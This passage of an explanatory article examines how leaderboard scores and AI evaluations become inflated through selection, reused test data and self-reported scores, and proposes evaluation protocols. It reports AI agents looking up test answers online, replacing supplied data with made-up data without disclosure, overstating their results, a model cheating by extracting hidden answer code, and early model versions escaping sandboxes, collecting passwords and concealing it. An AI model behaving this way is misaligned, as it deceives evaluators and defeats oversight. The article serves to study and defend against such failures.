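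In its reply, Arena promised to label a score provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, drops the ten-model condition, so the score of any model that a developer tested anonymously and then released stays preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. But the policy no longer gives the number of votes required, and it doesn't specify whether the old votes then drop out of the score.

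The paper had asked for five main changes, and Arena has made some of them.

| Demand in *The Leaderboard Illusion* | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every result, including those of private variants | Private results go only to the developer, who may also withdraw a variant during the test |
| Set a public limit on private variants | Every developer may test several, within the limits of Arena's capacity |
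| Retire models by the same rules for everyone | Arena may retire models that are outdated or worse than cheaper rivals, among other reasons |
| Disclose which models have been retired | A public list records all of them |
| Choose battles where the ratings are most uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with more battles for new and leading ones |

The rules are much stricter for models that are already public. Once testing starts, the developer can't stop it, and Arena publishes the result. This prevents the developer from hiding a bad score, but by then it has already used private tests to decide what to release.

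The policy also addresses developers testing one model and releasing another, a problem that fresh votes alone can't solve. A developer can get a preliminary score by offering a model on Arena shortly before its general release, but it must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, promise publicly to release the model within two weeks of the score, and keep it available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the released version.

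Removal from the leaderboard is a weak penalty for a model with a disappointing score, since the developer may want the score gone. But if the model is already on sale, cutting off access would also lose the developer customers.

The most useful missing number is how many variants each developer tested. Arena knows this number and could print it next to the score without revealing anything else about the variants. Until it does, outsiders can only ask, as Yang and Chen do, how many hidden variants a published lead could withstand. Fresh votes make the number less important for the final rating, but most of the publicity comes at launch, when the score is still preliminary.

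Few benchmarks can copy Arena's remedy, because few have thousands of visitors supplying new test data every day. The operator of a benchmark with fixed tasks has to either write new tasks or limit what participants can learn from the old ones.

### Caps, rounding and hidden final tests

Many leaderboards let participants submit a system, see its score, change something and submit again. The earlier example of twenty prompt edits showed how quickly this can inflate a score, even if nobody intends to cheat.

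Someone who does intend to cheat can go further without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes/no questions and reports exact scores. A participant submits 100 files of random answers. About half score slightly above 50% and half slightly below. The participant reverses all the answers in the low-scoring files, so that every file is now slightly better than chance on these questions, and then submits the majority answer to each question. This last file will score about 60%, or about 79% if the participant starts with 1,000 random files, but in either case it would score only about 50% on new questions.

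The obvious defence is to cap submissions, and the cap that matters is the total allowed while the same test data remains in use. A daily cap can sound strict and still allow a large total. Five submissions a day adds up to 300 over 60 days, which is enough for a score of about 67% in this example. One submission a week would allow only eight or nine over the same period, enough for about 53%.

Operators can also round the scores. In this example, rounding to the nearest percentage point does little to stop the attack, because random files typically differ from 50% by 1.6 points and the participant can still tell most of those that score above 50% from those that score below. Rounding to the nearest ten points would stop the attack but also hide most honest progress. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes both caps and rounding as poorly understood heuristics.

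A hidden final test offers better protection. The operator splits the test data into two parts, shows participants their scores on one part during the competition, and uses the other to decide the final ranking. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, works this way. In the attack above, the final score would fall to about 50%, because the participant received no feedback on the second part.

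For this to work, each participant has to name a final submission before the operator opens the hidden part. Scoring every submission on it and keeping the best would be oracle selection. Even with one final submission each, the winner's curse remains. If twenty teams are tied for best with a true success rate of 70%, and the hidden part has 1,000 questions, the winner's score will be up to 2.7 points too high on average, so a buyer still needs to test the winning system on new questions.

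The hidden part also loses its protection once participants know the results. An operator who reuses it the next season is running an ordinary leaderboard with a very low submission cap.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt limit what participants learn instead of how often they submit. Their method, the Ladder, compares each submission with the same participant's best so far. If the new one is better by more than a set margin, the leaderboard shows its rounded score. Otherwise the old score stays, and the participant learns only that the new submission was not clearly better. In the attack with random files, nearly all the files would leave the leaderboard unchanged, so the participant couldn't tell which to keep and which to reverse.

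The Ladder guarantees that the displayed score stays close to the true quality of the participant's best submission, even if each submission depends on all the earlier feedback. An earlier theoretical result had ruled out methods like this for the very similar goal of accurately estimating the quality of every submission in a long series. The Ladder avoids that obstacle because its guarantee covers only the best submission so far. Blum and Hardt also tested it on real submissions from a Kaggle competition and found that it still produced a useful ranking.

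The guarantee requires a lot of data, and it weakens if one person controls several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that with $M$ accounts, the Ladder needs a number of test examples roughly proportional to

$$\frac{M}{\varepsilon^3}$$

to keep the error below $\varepsilon$. Halving the error takes about eight times as many examples, compared with four times for an ordinary score. Ten accounts require about ten times as many examples as one. An operator therefore has to verify who is behind each account, and the same goes for any cap on submissions.

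### One bit of feedback

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a stricter version of the Ladder. After each submission, the participant learns only whether it beat the previous best. The paper's main example allows 50 submissions, of which at most 7 can be improvements, on a test with 5,000 examples.

The error bound comes from counting. For a single model chosen in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score on $n$ examples is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$:

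$$2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The participant's later models depend on the feedback, which is only a series of yes and no answers. Each possible series would lead to one particular model, so in principle someone could list all these models before the test begins. The evaluator then needs a bound that holds for every model on the list.

The list is fairly short. The first submission always counts as an improvement, since there is nothing to beat. By the time of improvement number $j$, the other $j-1$ improvements have occurred somewhere among the remaining 49 submissions, so the number of possible series is at most

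$$N_j=\binom{49}{j-1}.$$

Let $\delta_j$ be the chance of error allowed at improvement $j$. Multiplying Hoeffding's limit by $N_j$, setting the result equal to $\delta_j$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}.$$

With an overall error probability of 5% divided equally among the seven improvements, the bounds are:

| Improvement | Possible series of answers | Error bound (percentage points) |
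|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ±2.4 |
| 2 | 49 | ±3.1 |
| 3 | 1,176 | ±3.6 |
| 4 | 18,424 | ±3.9 |
| 5 | 211,876 | ±4.2 |
| 6 | 1,906,884 | ±4.5 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | ±4.7 |

There is a 95% chance that all seven scores lie within their bounds at the same time. If the bounds around an early model and a later one don't overlap, the participant has made real progress.

The same method gives ±1.9 points for a single model named in advance, so 50 rounds of feedback make the bound about two and a half times as wide, at ±4.7 points. With 500 submissions rather than 50, it rises only to about ±6.0 points. If the participant saw exact scores instead, there would be so many possible series that the bound for 50 submissions would grow to about ±20 points. The actual error would usually be much smaller, but the operator could no longer guarantee that.

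Without the limit on improvements, a participant could change one answer at a time, see whether the score went up, and so learn the hidden answers one by one. The original Ladder prevents this by ignoring gains smaller than its margin.

An operator has to fix both limits before testing starts. A participant that has used up the seven improvements needs new test data. The bound covers only what a participant learns from its own submissions, so the operator should treat participants that share results, or can see each other's scores on a public page, as one participant with one budget. Limits on feedback also can't correct for a model having seen the test data during training.

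Bertran and colleagues tested whether agents can still make progress with so little feedback. They had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and predicting which answers people prefer. They ran each kind of agent three times per task. In all eight tasks, agents that learned only whether each version was an improvement did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw exact scores, when tested on data neither had seen.

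For the five classification tasks, a more precise calculation gave bounds of about 0.6 to 2.5 points. The test scores differed from the scores on unseen data by 0 to 1.9 points, always within the bounds. An operator who switches to one-bit feedback may therefore lose very little, at least with agents that try broad changes of method. Someone fine-tuning a nearly finished system, where each change adds a fraction of a point, might need the exact scores more.

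### How much overfitting happens in practice

Benchmarks have driven progress despite their flaws, which is why Moritz Hardt, co-inventor of the Ladder, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In theory, years of reusing the same tests should have made their scores nearly meaningless.

The older evidence, which Bertran and colleagues summarize, is mostly reassuring. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Models scored noticeably lower on the new images, but those that had done better on the old tests generally did better on the new ones. If researchers had mainly been fitting models to the old test images, that advantage should have disappeared. In the same year, Roelofs and colleagues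 compared the public and final rankings of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

Several things may explain this. Mania and colleagues pointed out that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much luck can raise the top score. Feldman and colleagues showed that tests with many possible answers are harder to exploit than yes/no tests. Bertran and colleagues added that successful methods are usually simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for details that fit only one test.

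In a test of this idea, one agent developed a model with the help of test scores. A second agent condensed the method into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, and a third tried to reproduce the result from the prompt and the training data alone. In 38 of 41 cases, the third agent's score was at most 5% worse than the first agent's, in relative terms. Without the prompt, it only reached the level of the first agent's first attempt, so the prompt did carry useful information.

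The researchers then tried to cause overfitting by giving agents direct access to the test examples and telling them to do whatever it took to maximize the score. For several tasks, they also used smaller test sets or added wrong labels, which made memorization more rewarding. Many agents trained on the test examples. In 38 of 102 cases, the test score beat the score on unseen data by more than 10% in relative terms. An agent working from a short description failed to reproduce any of these 38 results. It also failed in 6 of the other 64 cases, which would be false alarms.

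An evaluator could check a suspicious leaderboard entry the same way. The developer would describe the entry's method in a few lines, and someone without access to the test would try to reproduce the score. But a failure may also mean that the description left out something important, as apparently happened with some of the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models.

Small leads may still be due to overfitting. The image benchmarks have at least 10,000 test images, while many tests of AI agents have a few hundred tasks. Schneider and colleagues (2025) found that overfitting is common when developers tune a model's settings on validation data. It is usually mild, but sometimes the chosen settings do worse on new data than the defaults. The reproduction check would miss most mild cases. Its 5% tolerance amounts to 3.5 points for a model with 70% accuracy, which is more than four times the median increase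 in the SWE-bench Verified record in 2025.

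## When an AI agent picks which of its own results to submit

A leaderboard operator can limit how many versions a company enters, but an AI agent may compare dozens of versions of its own work before it submits anything. The best-studied case is machine-learning engineering. MLE-bench consists of 75 past Kaggle competitions. The agent gets a dataset and a time limit, often 24 hours, to train a model and submit its predictions. Researchers then compare its score on hidden test data with the scores of the people who entered the original competition. They report either the agent's percentile among the human entries or the share of competitions in which it would have won a medal.

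### One run, step by step

Suppose the task is to recognize plant diseases in photographs, and the agent receives 10,000 labelled photos. A typical run goes like this:

1. The agent sets aside 1,000 photos as validation data and trains a model on the other 9,000.
2. It calculates the model's accuracy on the validation photos and records the score.
3. It changes something, such as the image size, trains again, and keeps the change if the validation score rises.
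4. After 24 hours it has 40 models and submits the one with the highest validation score.

The agent selects its own submission, so the hidden test score is a fair score of the whole system, but the validation score is not. The agent also uses the validation score to choose which model to submit.

Step 2 introduces noise. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its score on 1,000 photos has a standard error of about 0.95 points. If the 40 models were equally good and their errors were independent, the best validation score would be about 2 points too high on average. The excess would be smaller because the models are all tested on the same photos. If their errors had a correlation of 0.75, it would be about 1 point.

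Step 3 reuses the validation data, so the validation score can rise faster than the model improves, as in the earlier example of twenty prompt edits.

The score in step 2 is also self-reported, because the agent wrote the code that calculates it. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug from a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The competition used log loss, a measure of error for which zero is perfect. The agent's code stored the true outcomes as text but told the scoring function to expect numbers, and the function then returned 0.0 for any predictions. No later model can beat a perfect score, so an agent that keeps its best result would never replace this one.

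Such bugs do more harm when an agent chooses among many results, because the agent is likely to submit a result whose score a bug has inflated. A bug that makes a score too low usually leads the agent to pass over only one candidate.

### The submitted result and the best available one

To measure how well an agent chooses, researchers compare the test score of its submission with the highest test score among all its candidates, which is the score oracle selection would get. They often call the difference the selection gap. The gap doesn't always mean the agent chose poorly, because the highest test score may be partly due to luck.

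The earlier formulas for the best of $n$ candidates can separate the two causes. Suppose the candidates' true levels have a standard deviation of $t$, the validation scores add independent noise $v$, and the test scores add independent noise $u$. Picking by test score gives a result that exceeds the average candidate's by

$$e_n\sqrt{t^2+u^2}.$$

If the agent picks by validation score, only the real part of the winner's lead carries over to the test, which is on average

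$$e_n\,\frac{t^2}{\sqrt{t^2+v^2}}.$$

The following table shows the result for ten candidates with $t=2$ and $u=1$, in percentage points.

| Validation noise $v$ | Lead of the submitted candidate | Lead of the best test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.08 | 3.44 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 3.44 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.18 | 3.44 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 1.38 | 3.44 | 2.06 |

An agent that knew the true quality of every candidate would still show a gap of 0.36 points. The rest of the gap comes from noisy validation.

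Brilliantov and colleagues measured the gap on 29 MLE-bench tasks for five methods, all using the open model GLM 5.2 with one GPU and 24 hours per run. In the simplest method, best-of-N, the model works in separate sessions of up to six hours, each starting from scratch and producing one submission. In three other methods, each new session builds on an earlier solution. One method uses the latest solution, another uses the best so far, and the third chooses with UCB1, a rule that also tries neglected solutions. In the last method, Malena, a single session runs for the full 24 hours, and the agent can register as many submissions as it likes.

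| Method | Submitted result (percentile) | Best test score (percentile) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sessions (best-of-N) | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
| Sessions guided by UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Building on the best solution | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Building on the latest solution | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| One continuous session | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |

Independent sessions and the continuous session found almost equally good solutions, with ceilings of 71.0 and 71.2. The continuous session's submissions were still 5.1 percentile points better, so nearly all of its advantage came from picking better. Comparing only the ceilings would make the two methods look equivalent. Comparing only the gap between ceiling and submission can also mislead. Building on the latest solution had a small gap, but mainly because it produced fewer excellent candidates that the agent could fail to submit.

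Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the independent sessions chose badly because each session made its own validation split, so a candidate could score higher just because its split was easier. The formulas support this explanation, since candidates tested on different photos no longer share the chance error that comes from which photos were picked. The continuous session could reuse the same validation data and scoring code throughout.

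The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and its own follow-up experiment gives it only mixed support. The researchers gave the independent sessions 12 hours in total and tried three remedies:

| Condition | Submitted result | Best test score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict written rules for validation | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| One fixed validation set with hidden labels | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
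| A shared starting solution with a validation method | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

The fixed validation set reduced the gap by less than a point, which suggests that different splits were not the main problem. The shared starting solution had the smallest gap but also the worst submissions. It may have made the candidates more alike, so that picking the wrong one made less difference. The confidence intervals are wide, and the paper draws no strong conclusion from these figures.

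### Why three agents helped less than expected

Brilliantov and colleagues also ran three continuous sessions in parallel on 14 of the harder tasks. The ceiling rose from 69.3 to 71.8, but the submitted result rose only from 66.5 to 67.8, and the share of submissions that would have won a medal fell from 55.7% to 52.4%. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty, but they are what the formulas predict.

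In the example with $t=2$, $u=1$ and $v=2$, going from ten candidates to thirty raises the ceiling by 1.13 points and the submitted result by 0.71. Extra candidates always help an oracle more, because it picks the best one every time, while a noisy selector sometimes misses it. The three agents in the experiment also had to share one GPU, and each designed its own validation. If comparing scores across agents doubles the noise, the submitted result drops from 2.18 points above average with ten candidates to 1.83 with thirty.

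When the researchers let the three agents send each other messages, the gap grew to 9.7 percentile points. The agents produced a medal-winning solution in 53.0% of runs but submitted one in only 33.3%. The paper does not explain this, but it shows that a developer who reports the ceiling could present a harmful change as fairly mild.

### Moving the scoring outside the agent

This problem was larger in earlier systems. According to Hambardzumyan and colleagues, Toledo and colleagues found in 2025 that picking the final submission by test score instead of validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Results also got worse when agents ran longer. Researchers commonly blamed overfitting, meaning the solutions had adapted to the particular validation examples.

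AIRA2 tested this explanation by taking scoring away from the agents. Eight agents, each with its own GPU, develop solutions in parallel. A separate program, the orchestrator, decides which earlier solutions they build on, and it strongly favours high scores. In a pool of ten solutions, it would pick the top scorer about 45% of the time. One falsely high score can therefore misdirect nearly half of the next attempts, and the solution that received it may also be chosen as the final submission.

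Before the search begins, a random draw divides the labelled data into three parts. The benchmark's own test data forms a fourth.

| Data | Share of the labelled data | What the agents see | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | Examples and labels | Training the models |
| Search | 10% | Only the resulting score | Deciding which solutions to develop further |
| Selection | 10% | Nothing | Picking the final submission |
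| Test | None | No labels or scores | Measuring the final submission |

The data split stays the same for every candidate and repetition. When an agent finishes a solution, the orchestrator runs it in an isolated environment and calculates the score itself. A bug in the agent's own scoring code can still mislead the agent while it works, but it can't make the orchestrator record a perfect score. Because the search doesn't use the selection data, luck accumulated over many rounds doesn't affect the final comparison.

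A drawback of the protocol is that the agents have 20% less labelled data to train on, and AIRA2 does not retrain the chosen model on the withheld data afterwards. The systems that Hambardzumyan and colleagues compare with AIRA2 could train on all the labelled data.

The benefit was still large. On 30 MLE-bench tasks with outside scoring, the version of AIRA2 built on Gemini 3.0 reached the 71.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 76.0th after 72 hours. When the agents made their own splits and reported their own scores, it reached only the 56.8th and 56.3rd, so the extra two days improved results only with outside scoring. The paper's text gives the protocol's benefit as 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, while its results table implies 15.0 and 19.7, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

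Hambardzumyan and colleagues then looked for overfitting directly. If the solutions were adapting to the search data, picking the final one by its search score should work worse as the run continued. Instead, the test results kept improving, and picking by search score worked almost as well as picking by score on the untouched selection data. They concluded that noisy, inconsistent scoring had caused the earlier decline.

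This is good evidence that overfitting was not the main problem in runs of this length. The experiment removed the fixed split, the hidden labels and the outside scoring all at once, so it is less clear which part of the protocol helped. "Noise" here covers both lucky splits and bugs, which need different remedies. The result also concerns which solution gets picked. A search score can become too high even while the solutions improve, so nobody should publish it as the system's performance. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could return as agents get more computing power.

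The fixed validation set helped much less in the experiment by Brilliantov and colleagues. One likely reason is that independent sessions use validation scores only once, for the final choice, whereas AIRA2 uses them to steer every round for up to three days. The systems also used different models and hardware, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Answers that agents can find

Hiding the labels protects a score only if the agent can't get the answers elsewhere. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired three MLE-bench tasks whose files contained the answers. In a task on outlining structures in kidney images, the test folder contained files with those outlines. In another, on locating smartphones, the test folder contained the reference receiver's log. The files for the third, on recognizing gestures, included the correct labels for every test recording. The benchmark's maintainers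 knew about these flaws but had postponed the repairs to keep older leaderboard entries valid.

An agent can also find test answers on the internet. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tried AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine-learning research, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. They checked all the solution code by hand and found that only six of the 11 successes were clean. On a task with questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, matched the test questions to their published answers and built a lookup table. It scored 100%, compared with a previous record of 78%. On another task, it trained on data that included the test set.

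The three-way split can't prevent this, because a model that looks up answers does equally well on all three parts. The evaluator has to block access to the answers or read the code, at least for the winning solution, since a run that found the answers will usually have the highest score.

### Selectors that use the test results

Some agents can see the test results when they choose what to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that carry out whole research projects and write papers about them. Both use a language model to judge which of several experiments is the most promising.

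The researchers invented a task that could not have appeared in the systems' training data, in which a model has to work out a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes. They ran 20 projects on each system and took five experiments from each project, ranked from best to worst. In the control condition, the experiment with the best training and validation results also had the best test result. In the manipulated condition, the researchers reversed only the order of the test results, so the same experiment had the worst test result. Each system chose ten times per project, or 200 times per condition.

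| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, control | Agent Laboratory, manipulated | AI Scientist v2, control | AI Scientist v2, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Second | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| Third | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Fourth | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

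The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst experiment in the control condition, but in the other condition it picked the experiment with the worst validation result and the best test result about half the time. A selector that ignored the test results would have chosen the same way in both conditions. The trials are not fully independent, because they repeat the same 20 projects, but such a large change is hard to explain by chance.

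The experiment shows that the test results influence the choice, but not how much this inflates the scores in the finished papers. The inflation depends on the size of the test. Luo and colleagues used 10,000 test examples. If five equally good methods have a true accuracy of 70%, choosing the best score on a test of that size adds at most about 0.5 percentage points. On a test with 200 examples, it could add almost 4.

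Benchmarks can also give agents test feedback by design. In NatureBench, agents try to beat results published in *Nature* and its sister journals, and they can query the scoring service as often as they like. An agent succeeds on a task if its best score at any point in the run beats the published result by a set margin. Brilliantov and colleagues report that their agent, using the model Kimi K3, succeeded on 26.7% of 40 such tasks, and they correctly label the figure oracle selection. A user could repeat such a run only with access to an equally good scoring service. Where agents need some feedback, an evaluator can limit it to one bit per submission, as a leaderboard operator can.

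The two research systems also had some freedom to choose their tasks and metrics. Luo and colleagues asked them to select four of 20 benchmarks. When The AI Scientist v2 was given the best previous score on each benchmark, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest fifth of the benchmarks, compared with 18.0% without those scores. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list, whatever their difficulty. Neither system seemed to choose metrics to make its results look better, but the order of the metrics in the instructions affected which ones they chose. An evaluator can prevent these effects by fixing the tasks and metrics, just as a plan can fix the statistical analysis for an agent that analyses data.

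### What logs reveal about the choice

The final paper usually describes the chosen experiment and omits the others. To find out how much this omission hides, Luo and colleagues tested whether an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could recognize four kinds of fault in the systems' projects: unsuitable benchmarks, leaked test data, misused metrics and results chosen by test score. For each fault, they collected 200 projects, half of which had it.

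With only the paper, the auditor was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. For results chosen by test score, its accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70.0%. It caught 67% of the affected projects, up from 32%, while its false alarm rate changed little, from 25% to 27%.

A human referee might get more out of the paper. The experiment provided the logs and code at the same time, so it can't show which helped more. The researchers also planted some of the faults and edited the logs to match, whereas a developer who wanted to hide a fault would keep the logs from revealing it.

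Even with the logs, a flag from such an auditor is only a reason to look more closely. Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 projects, the agent chose its result by test score. The auditor would flag 67 of those, but also 243 of the other 900, so only about one flag in five would be correct.

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that had learned the true rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would mean something was wrong. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded this limit in five of 20 runs and reported 100% in three of them. The logs showed that in the suspicious runs it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and its papers did not always mention this. It had not trained on the test data. Evaluators can use the same method by including some tasks for which they know the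 highest score an honest system could reach.

An agent's summary of its own work deserves the same caution. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had agents try to invent a new training method for AI models. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method recently invented by humans that the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time, the best agent achieved 15% of the human method's gain, but the agents' write-ups overstated their results. Epoch AI could tell because it had an outside standard for comparison; on a question without one, a reader might have only the agent's account.

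A better record includes what the agent planned before it had a result. *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha et al., 2026) describes PRAXIST, a commercial system that can require its agents to write down what they will change, and what result would count for or against the idea, before they write any code. An outside program scores each attempt. The system then records whether the finding was positive, negative or uncertain, and which later attempts built on it. On MLE-bench, PRAXIST won medals in 60 of the 75 competitions, compared with 55 for Anthropic's Claude Code. PRAXIST still reports the highest-scoring solution among those it has confirmed, so the record doesn't remove the winner's curse, but a reader can use it to count how many solutions competed and see what happened to the rest.

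### Agents that choose their evidence

Agents that search for documents and write reports choose their evidence as well as their results. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, point out that every citation in such a report can be correct while the documents as a whole are one-sided. An agent that first reads a study supporting a claim may search for similar ones and stop before it finds any that disagree. Readers can't detect this from the finished report, because it doesn't include the documents the agent left out.

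Logs make a correction possible if they record how likely the agent was to open each document. Suppose there are ten studies, of which five support a claim (+1) and five oppose it (−1), so the true average is zero. At each step, the agent opens any given supporting study with a probability of 16% and any given opposing one with a probability of 4%. On average, the documents it reads will score $0.8-0.2=+0.6$. The auditor instead divides each score by ten times the probability of opening that document. A supporting study then counts as $+0.625$ and an opposing one as $-2.5$, and the average is

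$$0.8\times0.625-0.2\times2.5=0.$$

The correction is right on average but noisy, because a few rarely opened documents get large weights. On questions from medical reviews, a correction of this kind was slightly less accurate than a simple average of the documents the agent had read. Xiao and colleagues therefore combine the correction with a prediction for every document and shrink it towards that prediction. This reduced the error by 9.2% compared with the simple average, and by 60.1% for a publicly available research agent on a different set of questions.

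The method needs a known list of available documents, and each must have had some chance of being opened. If the agent could never have opened some of them, an auditor can only estimate a range. An ordinary transcript doesn't contain those probabilities, so the developer has to record them during the search.

### A procedure for agent-chosen results

An evaluator first has to decide whether to test the agent's own judgement or the agent together with an outside selector. AIRA2, for example, earned its score with its orchestrator, so a customer who runs the same model without the orchestrator should expect worse results.

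1. **Split the data before the run.** Keep separate parts for training, search, final selection and testing, and use the same split for every agent and every repetition. If labelled data is scarce, a smaller selection set leaves more for training but makes the final choice noisier.
2. **Check what the agent can reach.** Search its files for the answers, and block websites that publish them. If the task needs the internet, record every download.
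3. **Score the work outside the agent.** The agent should hand over code or predictions, and the evaluator's own program should calculate the score. Try that program on random predictions first, which would have exposed the log-loss bug at once.
4. **Limit the feedback.** The agent may see scores on the search data. It should see nothing from the selection or test data, and neither should any model that helps it choose.
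5. **Fix the rule for the final pick.** If an outside program chooses, it should take the candidate with the best score on the selection data. If the evaluation is meant to test the agent's judgement, the agent should name its choice before anyone opens the test results. In both cases, only that choice counts.
6. **Measure the ceiling afterwards.** Scoring the other candidates on the test data shows how much a better selector might gain. Publish this figure next to the submitted result, with the number of candidates, and label it as oracle selection.
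7. **Keep a log that the agent can't edit.** It should contain every attempt, including crashes and abandoned ideas, with the time, the code, the data used and the score that the selector saw. Brilliantov and colleagues had their agent register each submission together with its validation score. When they switched off this tool for a side experiment, they had no validation scores to choose by and could report only the ceiling.
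8. **Compare the write-up with the log.** Check first that the reported data, metric and number of attempts match. Then read the code behind the winning result and run it again.

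## When a developer picks the model version and the evidence that assessors see

An agent that picks its own submission affects one score, but a company that submits a model for a safety assessment can choose which version the assessors test, and often which internal records they read. The company may also want a low score, whereas the evaluated side wanted a high one in the cases discussed so far.

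### When a low score is the welcome one

Developers test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or automate AI research. A high score can oblige the company to add safeguards or delay a release, so the most convenient checkpoint to test is a weaker one. For tests of behaviour, such as whether the model deceives its users, the most convenient checkpoint is the best-behaved one. A company can end up testing a convenient checkpoint without planning to, because if it starts its safety tests early, it will test a version that hasn't finished training.

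Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 30% of 200 dangerous tasks. It has five checkpoints, each with a true success rate of 32%. A checkpoint chosen before testing has about a 25% chance of scoring below the threshold by luck. If the errors are independent, there is about a 76% chance that at least one of the five will score below it.

If the company reported the highest of the five scores, it would almost never miss the danger, but it would raise more false alarms. If the true rate were 28%, a single checkpoint would reach the threshold 29% of the time, and the highest of five would reach it 82% of the time. A false alarm takes up the company's time, while a missed danger may do much more harm to other people, so the highest score is sensible for a first screening. The company can then run a fresh test on the checkpoint that raised the alarm.

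How odd attempts are treated matters just as much. In June 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
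|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which here gives the safest-looking of the three figures. METR published all three but trusted none of them. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of its rivals partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

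### Which versions the assessors tested

A tested model can differ from the released one because training continued after the test. The test may also use a "helpful-only" variant, which has had less safety training, or leave out the public product's filters. These last two differences can help assessors learn more about the model's abilities, because a model that refuses every dangerous question looks incapable even if it knows the answers.

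In September 2026, Anthropic used a helpful-only variant of Claude Opus 5.5 to measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. The variant did better than Claude Opus 5 but slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, and it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. That rate is for the model without the extra safeguards that customers would encounter in production.

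Practice varies between developers, and between models from the same developer:

| Developer and model | Version tested | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 (2025) | An earlier checkpoint, which METR received a week before release | One version |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | One set of estimates, not split by version |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), check for deliberate underperformance | Two partly trained snapshots, the final one and a helpful-only variant | One random sample from all of them |
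| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) | An early snapshot | One version |
| DeepSeek, V3 and R1 (2025) | The public models, after release | Each model separately |

The GPT-4.5 entry comes from METR, and METR (2026) also describes the test of Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the relevant passage of that model's system card. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the DeepSeek tests as having had no company involvement. DeepSeek therefore had no chance to pick a special version for METR, but the tests came too late to influence the release.

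None of these results is a maximum across model versions. The check of Opus 4.6 drew 1,000 transcripts at random, so nobody could pick favorable ones, but mixing transcripts from four versions can hide a problem in one of them. If each version supplied 250 transcripts and only the final model underperformed on purpose, in 4% of its transcripts, the sample would contain about ten such cases. The overall rate would be 1%, compared with 4% in the model people will use.

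Testing an early snapshot can also make the final model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Further training usually adds ability, so the snapshot may score too low on tests of dangerous capabilities. But training may also improve behaviour. According to *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, earlier versions of the model escaped from restricted test environments, collected passwords and covered up what they had done. Such behaviour was much rarer in the final model.

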